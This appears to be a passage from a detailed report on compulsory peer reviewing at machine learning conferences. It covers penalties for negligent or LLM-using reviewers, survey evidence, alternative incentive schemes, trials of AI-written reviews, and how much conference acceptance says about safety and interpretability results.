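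For a reciprocal reviewer with one paper, a one-in-six chance of losing a submission that has a 27% chance of acceptance means about a 4.5% chance of losing an acceptance. A rejected author can also send the paper to another conference, so the loss may only be a few months' delay. In return, the reviewer could save many hours of work. The risk is several times higher for someone who pastes in unedited reviews, but anyone who knows how the trap works can reduce it almost to zero by rewording the text. ICML's penalty is therefore likely to make offenders more careful about pasting, but much less likely to make them read the paper.

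Conferences punished only the reviewers whom the threat had failed to deter. At EMNLP, 69 reviewers ignored the reminders and personal messages. At ICML, 506 were caught by a trap that had been public for weeks. These cases suggest that some reviewers don't follow announcements closely enough for a penalty to influence them. They don't show how many others wrote their reviews because of the threat.

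Measuring a penalty's effect on offences would require at least the number of offences in the year before it and the year after. No conference appears to have published both. CVPR's *Main Conference Program* for 2026 confirms that the conference kept its penalty for irresponsible reviewers, but the chairs' message doesn't give the number of papers they rejected under it, so readers can't tell whether cases rose or fell from the 19 in 2025.

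### Why shallow and mistaken reviews go unpunished

Every penalty that a conference has explained in detail was for something an organiser can establish without reading the paper, such as a missing review, an obvious placeholder, or the presence of a planted phrase. A review that misunderstands the main theorem is far more damaging than a late one, but proving the mistake requires understanding the theorem. Area chairs with a dozen papers each can't do this for every review, and the programme chairs who confirm the penalty know even less about the topic.

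CVPR's penalty reached only a small share of weak reviews. At three reviews per paper, its 2025 reviewers wrote at least 39,000 reviews, and area chairs rated 6% of them, more than 2,300, below expectations. Even if the conference removed 86 papers as a penalty, that number is small by comparison.

Conferences also have good reason to exempt honest mistakes, as CVPR did. If reviewers could lose their own papers for being wrong, the safest review would be a vague one that agreed with the others. A reviewer who suspected an error in a proof might not report it, because being wrong would put their co-authors' work at risk.

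Agarwal and colleagues wrote that ICML was judging only whether reviewers had kept an agreement, not the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions. Some of the 795 flagged reviews may have been accurate, and many reviews that ICML left alone were surely worse.

### Co-authors who lose their papers

The strongest complaint about these penalties is that they punish co-authors who did nothing wrong. If the 497 papers at ICML had five authors each, as many as 2,000 people lost a submission because of somebody else's reviews. A doctoral student can lose their only paper of the year because a senior colleague was careless, and few students can supervise a professor's reviewing. EMNLP's chairs called the effect on co-authors regrettable but kept the penalty.

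The severity of the penalty is also arbitrary. About three-quarters of the papers ICML rejected as a penalty would have been rejected anyway, so their authors lost only the reviews and some time, while the rest lost an acceptance for the same offence.

Organisers have few other means of enforcement, though. They can't withhold pay from unpaid reviewers, and expulsion from the pool doesn't deter people who never wanted to join, but almost everyone who reviews under a mandate cares about a submission. Removing the offender from the author list, as authors at EMNLP requested, would spare the co-authors, but it would also misstate who did the work. Groups could then neglect reviews knowing that one person would lose credit but the paper would survive.

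Shared liability is easiest to defend when co-authors can prevent the offence. In 2025, ACL Rolling Review asked research teams to check that all their members had submitted reviews on time. EMNLP also warned submitting authors by email that their paper could be rejected if a colleague didn't complete a registration form. Co-authors can easily check whether a colleague has finished reviewing, so peer pressure can work.

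Co-authors at ICML had no realistic way to find out whether a colleague had pasted a confidential paper into a chatbot. Rejecting their work could not have made them supervise that colleague better, though it might have encouraged them to choose a more trustworthy one next time. Two features make ICML's penalty fairer than it first appears. It applied only to papers that had named the offender as their reciprocal reviewer, and the ban on using language models did not cover anyone who had asked to use them. But that choice was not entirely free, because under ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* a single co-author's preference for the ban could commit the others to it.

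### Did the remaining reviews improve?

The only published measurement is a drop in poorly rated reviews at CVPR in 2025. Compulsory reviewing and the lighter load that came with it may have contributed as much to that drop as the penalty did. A comparison with 2026 would be no easier to interpret because the load changed again. CVPR had 25,149 reviewers for 16,092 papers in 2026, so at three reviews per paper, the average load fell from about 3.1 reviews to 1.9.

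ICML has not published any comparison of reviews before and after it announced the rejections. The penalty can have had only a small direct effect on average review quality. Even if all 795 reviews were worthless and area chairs replaced each of them with a good one, the share of worthless reviews written under the ban would have fallen by only 1.5 percentage points. Area chairs also had to find new reviewers late in the process, and the full sets of reviews already written for some of the rejected papers were wasted. Agarwal and colleagues warned that reviewers whose papers had just been rejected might stop responding, which would harm the discussion of the other papers assigned to them.

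NeurIPS is in the best position to measure an effect, because its milder penalty targets lateness and OpenReview records when each review arrives. The organisers could compare how often reviewers with and without a submission were late, before and after 2025. Only reviewers with submissions could lose access to their reviews, so if their punctuality improved more than the others' did, the penalty would be the likely reason. The comparison would not show whether they also read papers more carefully.

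## What authors and reviewers say, and what critics propose instead

Conferences have punished only the reviewers whose offences were easy to prove. Most complaints concern reviews that break no rule, and researchers usually study them through surveys.

### Three surveys

*ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (Rao, Payan and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey about open reviewing, the practice of publishing anonymous reviews. The programme chairs of ICLR 2025 sent it to the conference's authors, reviewers, area chairs and organisers, and it stayed open for twelve days from late August 2025. Of the 4,102 people who began it, 2,385 finished. ICLR had 18,325 reviewers that year, and the invitation also went to authors who had not reviewed, so fewer than 13% of those invited finished.

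The survey questions did not cover compulsory reviewing, but some covered motivation. About 48% of respondents agreed that they feel more incentive to write a good review when a conference might publish it, and 15% disagreed. Publishing reviews is therefore a possible alternative to punishing reviewers, but it may deter some authors. About 28% of authors said they sometimes avoid conferences that publish rejected papers along with their reviews, and more than half of those who gave a reason feared that later reviewers would hold the rejection against them.

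Of the 494 people who added comments at the end, 40 wanted reviewers to be more accountable, 31 wanted more direct incentives, and another 61 wanted conferences to name their reviewers, or at least the worst ones.

Rao and colleagues also looked at whether openness affects the reviews themselves. They had a language model check reviews of accepted papers against the papers. It judged 87.6% of the checkable statements correct at ICLR 2023, which published everything, and 81.1% at NeurIPS 2022, which published rejected papers only if the authors agreed. The comparison is weak because the conferences differed in other ways. The model also counted a complaint about a missing experiment as correct if the authors replied that they had added it, and authors replied more often at ICLR.

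Much less is public about the author survey for the NeurIPS 2025 Datasets and Benchmarks track. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (Zhong, 2026) reports that roughly 25% of respondents thought review quality needed improvement, but does not give the number of respondents, the response rate or the wording of the question. The wording matters because 25% would be high for a problem authors raised unprompted but low for one they ticked on a list.

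Software engineering is a useful comparison because its conferences rely mostly on invited volunteers. For *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering*, Bogner and Verdecchia (2026) collected 120 responses to a 22-question survey about workload, review quality and language models. They recruited through personal contacts, social media and emails to three programme committees, so the response rate is unknown. Two-thirds of the respondents held tenured posts and only four were doctoral students.

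| Quality in the past year | Reviews the respondent wrote | Reviews the respondent received |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 16 | 2 |
| High | 87 | 27 |
| Medium | 16 | 58 |
| Low | 1 | 28 |
| Very low | 0 | 5 |

While 97 survey respondents named constructive, actionable feedback among their own strengths, 59 said that other people's reviews were often generic and gave authors nothing to act on. Bogner and Verdecchia think it likely both that these reviewers are much better than their colleagues and that they overrate themselves.

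Of the 120 respondents, 110 said a heavy workload kept them from writing better reviews, and 64 said they received papers too far from their expertise. Machine learning researchers make the same complaints about compulsory reviewing. A mandate may worsen these problems, but they also exist without one.

### What a rating of a review measures

In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues tested how well people judge reviews at NeurIPS 2022. They collected 24,638 evaluations of 9,870 reviews from 7,740 volunteers. Some were authors judging reviews of their own papers, and others were reviewers, area chairs or outsiders with relevant expertise.

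The experiment with padded reviews, mentioned earlier, used ten real reviews. The researchers padded each one by repeating its summary, copying in the paper's abstract and writing out the answers to multiple-choice questions, which increased the average length from 268 words to 755 without adding any content. They then randomly gave each of 458 people who had not seen the originals either a short or a padded version. The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale, and the difference was largest for whether the review covered everything it should. Area chairs also scored the padded reviews higher, by about 0.39 points.

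Authors were also biased against reviews that recommended rejecting their paper. They scored these reviews 1.4 points lower than reviews that recommended accepting it, after the researchers accounted for length and for quality as other people judged it. Two people evaluating the same review disagreed 28% to 32% of the time, about as often as reviewers disagree about papers.

Both biases can create false trends. If the share of reviews recommending rejection rose from 60% to 70%, authors' average rating of their reviews would fall by about 0.14 points even if reviewers worked just as carefully. Language models could raise ratings by making reviews longer. Authors' complaints are therefore poor evidence that a mandate lowered review quality, and higher ratings from area chairs are not much better evidence that the mandate improved it.

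Ratings of reviews do contain some information. Goldberg and colleagues cite an older experiment in which medical editors rated reviews of an invented manuscript with known flaws, and reviewers who found more of the flaws received somewhat higher ratings. Comparing ratings between groups of reviewers is also safer when the groups wrote reviews of similar length and the raters have nothing at stake.

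### The "slow-acting poison"

Zhong criticizes the universal mandate, under which every qualified author must be available to review, as at EMNLP 2025. He calls it a "slow-acting poison" that lowers review quality. He argues that many qualified authors are unsuited to general reviewing but can't decline even when they know this, and that people who review only to protect a submission will do as little as they can.

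Some authors are certainly unsuited to review the papers they receive. Zhong notes that AAAI told its 2026 reviewers to "do your best" with papers outside their expertise. But his argument depends on the stronger claim that drawing on authors makes the reviewer pool noticeably worse. The NeurIPS 2020 ratings described earlier showed little or no gap between authors and invited reviewers. However, NeurIPS could still leave authors out of the pool, so the result may not hold under a universal mandate, which is meant to use nearly all of them.

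Whether authors can decline to review is a matter of rules rather than evidence, and the rules have already become less strict. Zhong reports that since July 2025, ACL Rolling Review has let qualified authors who lack the relevant expertise ask for an exemption, though it seldom accepts lack of time as a reason. Requiring one reviewer per paper avoids much of the problem, because the co-authors can choose whoever is best suited to review.

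The claim about minimum effort is the most plausible and the least tested. It agrees with the simple effort model discussed earlier, and reviewers at ICML 2026 who admitted misusing language models often blamed their workload. But no conference has published a comparison of how much effort reciprocal reviewers and volunteers put in. In software engineering, 82 of Bogner and Verdecchia's 120 respondents also called shallow reviews a frequent fault. Overload could produce such reviews whether or not reviewing was mandatory.

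Zhong suspects that forced reviewing contributes to researchers' unhappiness, but he lists the lack of numerical results as a limitation. Instead of data, he offers three cases from his own reviewing. In one, another reviewer criticised a benchmark paper because some of the methods it tested had performed badly, although the purpose of a benchmark is to expose such failures. Zhong alerted the area chair, and the conference accepted the paper. He doesn't say whether the other reviewer was reviewing by choice.

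He also argues that conferences can't rerun history to test their rules. But they can randomise within a single year, as ICML did with its two policies on language models. A trial of compulsory reviewing would, however, need a better measure of quality than area chairs' impressions.

### Why organisers keep the duty

Organisers answer that somebody has to write the reviews. When NeurIPS first required authors to agree to review, it said the rule would enlarge the reviewer pool and spread the work more fairly among those who submit papers, according to Synced. ACL Rolling Review expected some authors to find its first rule harsh, but argued that covering three reviews is a low bar because each paper also takes the time of an area chair, a senior area chair and the people who make the final decision.

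When authors have no duty to review, the number of reviewers can fail to keep up with submissions. The journal TMLR's submission guidelines don't oblige authors to review. *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) lists 2,026 reviewers, down from 2,098 a year earlier. Over the same period submissions rose from about 100 a month to about 150, so submissions per reviewer grew by more than half.

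Submissions to TMLR then grew faster. In *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026), Jessica, a contributor to a statistics blog hosted by Columbia University, writes that the journal used to receive 500 submissions about every 60 days and now receives as many every 19, or roughly 9,600 a year instead of 3,000. TMLR gives reviewers at most six papers a year by default and assigns at least three reviewers to each paper. At those settings, the old rate required about 1,500 reviewers and the new one requires about 4,800, more than twice as many as the journal had in 2024. Editors can reject weak papers before review, which reduces the number of reviewers needed, but the gap is still large.

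Zhong accepts this point. He writes that the system would collapse if everyone could opt out without consequences, and he proposes "sensible opt-outs" together with accountability for each author's share. The disagreement is about how many people a conference can excuse. Xing and Brian's estimate of ICLR's unused reviewing capacity suggests that the 2026 conference could have excused about two in five of its qualified authors if the others had all written three reviews.

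Requiring more authors to review does not keep the reviewing load low for long if submissions keep rising. ACL Rolling Review expected the average load to fall when it began requiring every qualified author to review, but the surge in submissions in May 2026 raised it.

### Credits that reviewers can spend

Zhong would replace the uniform duty with "OpenReview Points", a currency that researchers earn by reviewing. His illustrative prices are:

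| Earning points | Points | Spending points | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary review | 1 | Skip one reviewing duty | 5 |
| An emergency review | 2 | Excuse a co-author from theirs | 10 |
| Recognition as an outstanding reviewer | 3 extra | Request another expert reviewer | 50 |
| | | Free registration | 100 |

Authors would also deposit perhaps ten points with each paper and get them back if it was accepted or was at least a fair attempt, which would give them a reason to hold back unfinished work. This relies on reviewers' most dependable judgment, since the NeurIPS committees agreed most on papers that clearly deserved rejection.

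The main attraction is that people could choose when to review. A researcher with no paper at NeurIPS could review there, then skip the duty at ICLR while revising their own submission. At Zhong's example rates, though, the system would add little reviewing capacity, because five ordinary reviews earn an exemption from about five reviews. Free registration would take 100 ordinary reviews, or about 300 hours at three hours each, which is far less generous than ICML's current practice of giving it to the top quarter of reviewers every year. Zhong stresses that the numbers are hypothetical and that he lacks the data to set real ones.

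To prevent cheating, he proposes that reviewers could not sell or give away points, that conferences would limit how many reviews a person could write for points, and that repeated use of a privilege would require more points. Newcomers would start with a balance of points. A paper's other reviewers could vote to deduct points for a poor review if the vote was nearly unanimous and the area chair agreed.

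The voting is the weakest part of the plan. Goldberg and colleagues found that people disagree about the quality of reviews and rate padded ones more highly, so voters could penalise a short, accurate review and spare a long, empty one. Requiring near-unanimous votes would protect innocent reviewers but let many bad reviews through. The currency would also be worth little unless several conferences accepted it, and Zhong concedes that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR rarely collaborate explicitly. He suggests starting with the conferences that share ACL Rolling Review, which already apply some penalties jointly.

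### Letting authors grade their reviewers

Kim, Lee and Lee, whose paper appeared a year before Zhong's, want authors to rate reviews, and they designed a procedure to limit retaliation. Kim and colleagues would release each review in two parts:

1. Authors first see the summary, the strengths and the reviewer's neutral questions. They rate how well the reviewer understood the paper and whether the questions show careful reading.
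2. Once the authors have submitted their ratings, which they can't change, they see the weaknesses and the score.

The conference would also generate a review with a language model and send it to authors, labelled as such, so they could recognise a human reviewer who had submitted something similar. Area chairs would see each reviewer's average rating across several papers, which should reduce the effect of a single hostile author.

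The delay addresses the bias that Goldberg and colleagues measured, since authors would rate the review before learning its recommendation. But it also hides the criticisms, and Zhong objects that a review's quality depends largely on whether those are sound. Zhong adds that reviewers could earn good ratings by writing generous praise. Kim and colleagues foresee inflated praise and propose a length limit. According to Zhong, they also acknowledge that the procedure can't deal with poor negative reviews, the kind most authors complain about. Language models make the problem harder, because a fluent summary and a polite list of strengths are the easiest parts of a review to generate.

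The ratings would count toward rewards for reviewers, including digital badges on their public profiles. Kim and colleagues cite a higher-education study in which badges for peer review increased participation and produced richer comments, but students on a discussion board are not closely comparable to researchers with five papers to review. Ten of the 14 major AI conferences that Kim and colleagues surveyed already published lists of outstanding reviewers in 2024, and Zhong doubts that more symbolic recognition would change much.

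Free registration is a more material reward. Under older guidelines, NeurIPS gave it to the 8% of reviewers whom area chairs rated highest. Zhong estimates that NeurIPS 2025 offered it to more than 1,900 people, or about 9% if all were among its 20,518 reviewers. Such prizes are easy to administer, but they depend on area chairs' judgments, which favour long reviews. They also do little to improve the weakest reviewers' work, since someone planning to write five superficial reviews has no realistic chance of winning and loses nothing by missing out.

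### Quotas that reward reviewers

TMLR links reviewing to the right to submit. Under its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, each author has an annual budget, and every submission uses an amount that depends on its number of authors, even if the editors reject it without review. The rule has two parameters, 2 for one author and 9 for nine authors, which appear to mean that a person could submit two papers a year alone or nine as one of nine authors. Both numbers double for reviewers and editors, to 4 and 18. Every co-author must have enough budget left.

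This works better than a mandate in one respect, because someone who would review poorly can decline and accept a smaller allowance, while a prolific author has a strong reason to join the pool. But the guidelines give the larger allowance to any reviewer, without specifying a minimum number of reviews or a standard of quality. And if a paper with more authors uses less of each author's allowance, a group leader close to the limit gains by adding names, although TMLR requires every listed author to have contributed substantially.

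Zhong is sceptical of all quotas. At ICLR 2025 the most prolific author appeared on 42 submissions, but nobody was first author of more than seven. He suspects that groups would respond to a limit by removing minor contributors from the author list and submitting the papers anyway, though he says he has no direct evidence. TMLR's limit is low enough that it could also affect the main authors.

Quotas apply equally to careful and careless papers. In September 2026, TMLR reported that one of its editors-in-chief had invited authors to discuss ten submissions that were headed for desk rejection. Most could not answer basic or technical questions about their own papers.

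### Machine-written reviews

If language models could write some of the reviews, conferences would need to compel fewer authors to review. AAAI ran the largest trial of this idea for its 2026 conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) describes a system that wrote one clearly labelled review of each of 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar each. It examined each paper in five stages, covering story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to test calculations and search the web for earlier work, and it criticised and revised its own draft. The reviews contained no score or recommendation, and AAAI used them in addition to at least two human reviews per paper.

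Replacing one human review of each paper with a machine review would have saved about 69,000 hours, assuming three hours per review. Whether that would be wise depends on how good the machine reviews are.

Authors and committee members submitted 5,834 ratings of individual reviews on a scale from -2 to 2. They rated the AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors (by 0.67 points) and raising points nobody had considered (0.61). They thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues (0.38) and to contain technical errors themselves (0.22). Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

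Biases in Goldberg and colleagues' study probably favored the AI reviews. These reviews were longer than readers wanted, and they didn't recommend acceptance or rejection, so authors had no rejection to resent. Authors preferred the AI reviews by a wider margin than committee members did. The sample was also small and self-selected, as authors rated AI reviews only 575 times, at most once for every 40 papers. But committee members preferred the AI reviews too, so bias among authors can't explain the whole result.

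King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with a higher standard of human review. They used 124 papers from a Harvard service that pays outside experts to review drafts before journal submission. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their human review as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, once with only the manuscript and the instructions given to the humans, and once with a specially written prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, a model from another company, compared the reviews, and former journal editors judged a sample.

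The AI reviews scored much higher than the human reviews on every criterion. They contained about a third as many incorrect claims and no invented sources. King and Worthington checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts, and rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether the judge simply preferred machine prose. The AAAI trial found more errors in AI reviews than in human ones, perhaps because it ran earlier, in late 2025, with an older model.

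Their experts were advising authors on how to improve a draft, but conference reviewers also have to help choose between papers, and the evidence on that task is much less favourable. Verma asked six OpenAI models to review 137 papers submitted to the 2017 ACL conference, using the conference's own instructions. Four models accepted nearly all of the papers and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds, while the conference had accepted less than a quarter. The models are now old, and Verma gave them no target acceptance rate. A model that accepts too many papers could still be useful if it ranked them correctly, but organisers could not use its verdicts as votes.

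AI reviews may also be too similar to one another. *More Versus Better* (2026) found that AI-written reviews at *Organization Science*, a management journal, covered a narrower range of topics than human reviews and were less well written. Conscripted reviewers may each notice something different, but several reviews from one model could all miss the same flaw, so the first AI review of a paper probably adds more than a second or third would.

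Other comparisons of AI and human reviews are mixed. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study at a cardiology journal in which two editors, who did not know which reviews were machine-written, preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers.

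Since July 2026, TMLR has given every submission one AI review that assesses only whether the work is sound, alongside the usual human reviews. Checking proofs and calculations is laborious, so tired reviewers are likely to skip it, and it depends less on taste than judging importance does. The experiment doesn't reduce the number of reviewers TMLR needs while the human reviews continue, but it could make the published papers more reliable.

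Researchers were divided about official AI reviews before AAAI tried them. In Rao and colleagues' survey, 56% opposed them and 44% favoured them. In AAAI's survey, 61.5% expected AI reviews to be useful in future and 14.5% did not. The questions differ because a person can find AI reviews useful and still not want a conference to issue them.

UT Austin's *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026) describes a follow-up under way at EMNLP 2026, in which researchers are comparing the usefulness and factual accuracy of reviews by different AI tools. Accuracy will be the more informative measure if the raters check each claim against the paper under review, because a padded or flattering review can seem useful even when its claims are wrong.

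## What acceptance tells a reader about a safety or interpretability result

Safety research studies how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. Interpretability research tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Policymakers, companies and journalists use results from both fields, but few of them can check the work themselves. Many therefore treat conference acceptance as a sign that a result is right. Whether they should depends on who reviews these papers and what a reviewer can check.

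### Eight hundred submissions to one workshop

The most detailed figures for either safety or interpretability come from the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, which ran alongside ICML in 2024, NeurIPS in 2025 and ICML in 2026. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to take a network's internal computations apart and describe them step by step. The workshop received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026, and the last increase took seven months.

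In 2026, the workshop's programme chairs ran two automated checks before reviewing began. The first used Pangram, the detector ICML used to classify its own reviews, to flag abstracts that looked heavily machine-written. The second searched bibliographies for invented references. One of the chairs then read every flagged paper, and they desk-rejected 59 of the 801 for incomprehensible abstracts or egregious fabrication. Although the chairs are experts in the subject, they often read an abstract three times without working out what it claimed. Many weak papers still reached reviewers, who complained about the time they took.

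Some of the growth came from single-author papers, which rose from 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026. The share of submissions from people who were first author of more than one rose from 6% to 19%, and one person was first author of six. Both kinds of paper contained more machine-written text than average.

The workshop mostly rejected such work. Heavily flagged papers had a much lower acceptance rate than the rest, and more than 90% of the spotlight papers, its top tier, had under a quarter of their text flagged. People who read only the accepted papers therefore saw less of the problem than the reviewers did.

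In 2024 the detector classified almost all of the reviews as human-written. In 2026 it flagged some of the text as AI-generated in half of the reviews, and all of the text in 17%. If every paper had three reviews and the fully flagged ones were spread at random, about 43% of papers (1 − 0.83³) would have had at least one.

The chairs found 24 heavily AI-written papers that had at least one AI-written review and one human review. The AI-written reviews scored these papers 1.38 points higher on average than the human ones. With three reviews per paper, replacing one human review with an AI-written one would raise such a paper's average by almost half a point. Each comparison is between reviews of the same paper, so differences in quality between papers can't explain the gap. But 24 papers is a small sample, and reviewers chose whether to use a model, so those who did may also be people who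 give generous scores.

### What the detector measures

Pangram estimates whether a passage reads like language model output. It can't show whether a model also ran the experiments or whether the results are right. A researcher who writes poor English may do careful work and have a model rewrite the paper, and a worthless experiment may be written up without a model's help. Similarly, a flagged review might come from a reviewer who read the paper closely and used a model to tidy the notes.

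False alarms are a smaller concern. The workshop's chairs followed a method from NeurIPS (2026), which had found a surprisingly high share of AI-written text in its position paper submissions. According to NeurIPS, internal and external audits found that Pangram's false positive rate was below 0.1%. At that rate, Pangram would wrongly flag fewer than one of the workshop's 801 papers on average. As a control, NeurIPS also ran Pangram on papers from 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

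Critics have accused the detector of flagging people who write English as a second language. Jessica, in *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars*, finds no solid evidence for this and notes that existing audits of such writers' texts suggest otherwise.

The workshop's results for reviews are less precise than those for papers. The detector scores text in chunks, and a review usually has only one or two in each section of the form, so a single misjudged chunk can change how it classifies the whole review. Still, it flagged almost nothing in 2024, so false alarms probably don't explain the 17% in 2026. Reviewers who reworded a model's output may have escaped detection, which would make the true share higher.

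### Workshop papers and conference papers

"Accepted at ICML 2026" can refer to the main conference or to one of its workshops, and authors don't always say which. Workshops usually take shorter papers and unfinished work, and they review them more lightly, often with no rebuttal. Authors can normally submit the same work to a main conference later. In 2026 the interpretability workshop had room for roughly 200 posters in person and accepted other papers that met its standard as virtual posters, so it didn't have to turn away good papers as a conference with limited space does.

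One advantage of a workshop is that everyone involved works on nearly the same subject. A main conference has to match tens of thousands of papers with reviewers, and under a reviewing mandate some of those reviewers know only a neighbouring topic.

The workshop's figures shouldn't be generalized to interpretability papers at the main conferences. According to NeurIPS, Pangram classified only 1% of the accepted ICLR 2026 papers it examined as AI-generated. The workshop's higher figures cover all its submissions, most of which the public never saw.

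### Is a 6 in interpretability the same as a 6 elsewhere?

ICLR publishes its ratings, so a reader can look up the scores behind an acceptance. But different reviewers judge different topics, and nothing in the process makes their scales match. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) used 50,289 papers from ICLR 2021 to 2026 to test whether papers with the same average score had the same chance of acceptance, in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*.

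Among papers with an average score of about 5, the conference accepted 52.6% in the five topics with the highest acceptance rates and 6.6% in the five with the lowest. Xu and colleagues warn that this is the largest gap they observed, not a typical one. The comparison also pools six years of data, and the score a paper needed for an even chance of acceptance fell by 0.33 to 1.09 points from 2024 to 2026, depending on the area. A topic with most of its papers in 2026 would look easier to get into for that reason alone.

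In 2026, acceptance rates for papers scoring about 5 typically differed by 6.2 percentage points between two topics. Much of this gap could be chance. If each topic had about 60 papers at that score and a true acceptance rate of 40%, random variation alone would produce a typical gap of about six points.

In a stricter test, a paper's topic helped predict its acceptance only slightly once its score and year were known. The test statistic was 180. If topic made no difference, its expected value would be about 146, and a value of at least 180 would occur about 3% of the time. Reviewers' confidence, review length and the amount of discussion did not explain the remaining effect.

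Xu and colleagues do not give a separate figure for safety or interpretability. The nearest topic they list is reducing hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. ICLR accepted 28.7% of those papers in 2026, compared with 28.5% of all papers. In 2025 it accepted 41% of them, compared with 32.2% overall, but there were only 39. As a group, ten fast-growing topics including this one had a 32.5% acceptance rate in 2026, compared with 24.6% for ten established topics in decline, though the two groups had nearly the same median scores. Interpretability is also growing fast, so its papers may be accepted slightly more often than other papers with similar scores. The difference between the two groups could also arise because area chairs have good reasons, not reflected in the scores, to prefer papers on newer subjects.

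A reader shouldn't treat a small difference in score between an interpretability paper and, say, a robotics paper as a difference in quality. The text of the reviews is more useful because it shows what the reviewers examined.

### Correct results and interesting ones

The ICLR chairs say reviewers judge correctness and significance, and a paper can have either without the other. The chairs of COLM, the Conference on Language Modeling, wrote a post about "theoryslop" and "slopterpretability", which the ICLR chairs cite when they argue that current AI systems have poor taste in research questions even when their answers are correct. A paper of that kind might accurately describe an unimportant feature of a small network. Rejecting it is reasonable, but the rejection is not evidence that its claims are false.

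The opposite case is more dangerous for a reader. A striking claim about deception in a language model is important if true, and reviewers may be keen to see it published, but testing it can take far longer than the three or four hours they spend on a review.

| What the paper relies on | What a reviewer can do in a few hours | What usually goes unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Argument from results to conclusion | Read it and look for gaps | Little, if the reviewer knows the subject |
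| Comparisons and controls | See which ones are missing and ask for them | Whether the authors ran them fairly |
| References | Look up a few | Most of the list |
| Proofs and calculations | Follow the main steps | Long appendices |
| Released code | Skim it, perhaps run a small example | Whether it produces the reported numbers |
| Large training runs | Judge whether the set-up is sensible | The results, since a rerun may cost more than the reviewer's budget |
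| An unreleased model | Read the authors' description | Almost everything about the model's behaviour |
| An explanation of a network's inner workings | Judge whether it is plausible | Whether a different explanation fits equally well |

Reviewers and chairs often skip even easy checks. ACL rejected papers from its 2026 conference because they contained invented references, after reviewers, area chairs and senior area chairs had judged them worthy of acceptance. A reviewer can find a false reference in a minute or two without special knowledge, but no reviewer has the access needed to find a bug in an experiment on a model that only one company can use.

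Safety papers often have this problem because the behaviour of the most capable models matters most. A company may report that its unreleased model broke a rule in 3% of tests. Reviewers can ask how the company chose the tests, how it defined breaking the rule and how much the rate changes with the wording of the prompt, but they can't run the model to check the rate.

Reviewers could in principle repeat many interpretability experiments, because researchers often work with small or openly available models. But the results are explanations, and people easily accept explanations that make sense to them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) argues that researchers should treat explanations as statistical estimates, test them against specific alternatives and report how uncertain they are. It also raises the problem of identifiability, in which the available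 data may fit several incompatible explanations of the same network. A reviewer who sees only one of these explanations has no reason to doubt it.

### How far an acceptance should move a reader

The effect of a piece of evidence can be written in terms of odds, the chance that something is so divided by the chance that it isn't:

odds after acceptance = odds before × (chance that a good paper is accepted ÷ chance that any other paper is accepted)

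The numbers here come from simulations of ICLR by Arbuzov and colleagues, which accept 32% of papers. A "good" paper is one in the top 32% by the part of quality that reviewers agree on.

| | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a good paper is accepted | 67.5% | 58.5% |
| Chance that any other paper is accepted | 15.3% | 19.5% |
| Acceptance multiplies the odds by | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Chance that a paper is good, before the decision | 32% | 32% |
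| The same, after acceptance | 67.5% | 58.5% |
| The same, after rejection | 15.3% | 19.5% |

An acceptance in 2027 is therefore about two-thirds as strong a piece of evidence as one in 2023. The multiplier also applies to readers who start with a different estimate. Someone who gives a paper a 10% chance of being good should raise that to 25% after a 2027 acceptance, and someone who starts at 50% should move to 75%. This assumes that the reader's first impression doesn't rest on the same things that impressed the reviewers. If a famous laboratory's name on a public preprint swayed both, for example, the acceptance adds less information.

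Earlier rejections make an acceptance weaker evidence that a paper is good, and readers rarely hear about them. Suppose authors submit the same paper up to three times to conferences like ICLR 2027. If we treat all good papers alike and all others alike, a good paper has about a 93% chance of eventually getting in, and any other paper has about a 48% chance. Acceptance then multiplies the odds that the paper is good by about 1.9 instead of 3.0. In practice, authors revise between attempts, so some later acceptances are deserved.

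The ratings are more informative than the decision. At the 2027 noise level, with three reviews and ignoring the coarseness of the rating form, a paper just above the cutoff has only about a 41% chance of being in the top 32%, while a paper with an average rating in the top 2% has about a 92% chance. Arbuzov and colleagues also found that 22% of the papers on the simulated 2027 list came from the bottom half of the pool. A reader who can see the ratings should be much less impressed by an acceptance just above the cutoff.

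These figures concern what reviewers would agree on, which may be wrong. Acceptance is evidence that a result is true only to the extent that reviewers notice errors and reject papers because of them. To see how much this matters, suppose a paper has three reviewers, each has the same chance of noticing a serious flaw, and the conference rejects the paper if any of them does. Suppose also that flawed papers are otherwise as attractive as sound ones.

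| Chance that each reviewer notices the flaw | Chance that at least one does | Acceptance multiplies the odds of soundness by | A reader who started at 50% should move to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 1.03 | 51% |
| 10% | 27% | 1.4 | 58% |
| 20% | 49% | 2.0 | 66% |
| 50% | 88% | 8.0 | 89% |

The chances in the first column are hypothetical. For a result from an unreleased model or a huge training run, the top row is probably more realistic than the bottom one. If the likely mistake is a missing control, which reviewers can see from the text, a middle row is more realistic.

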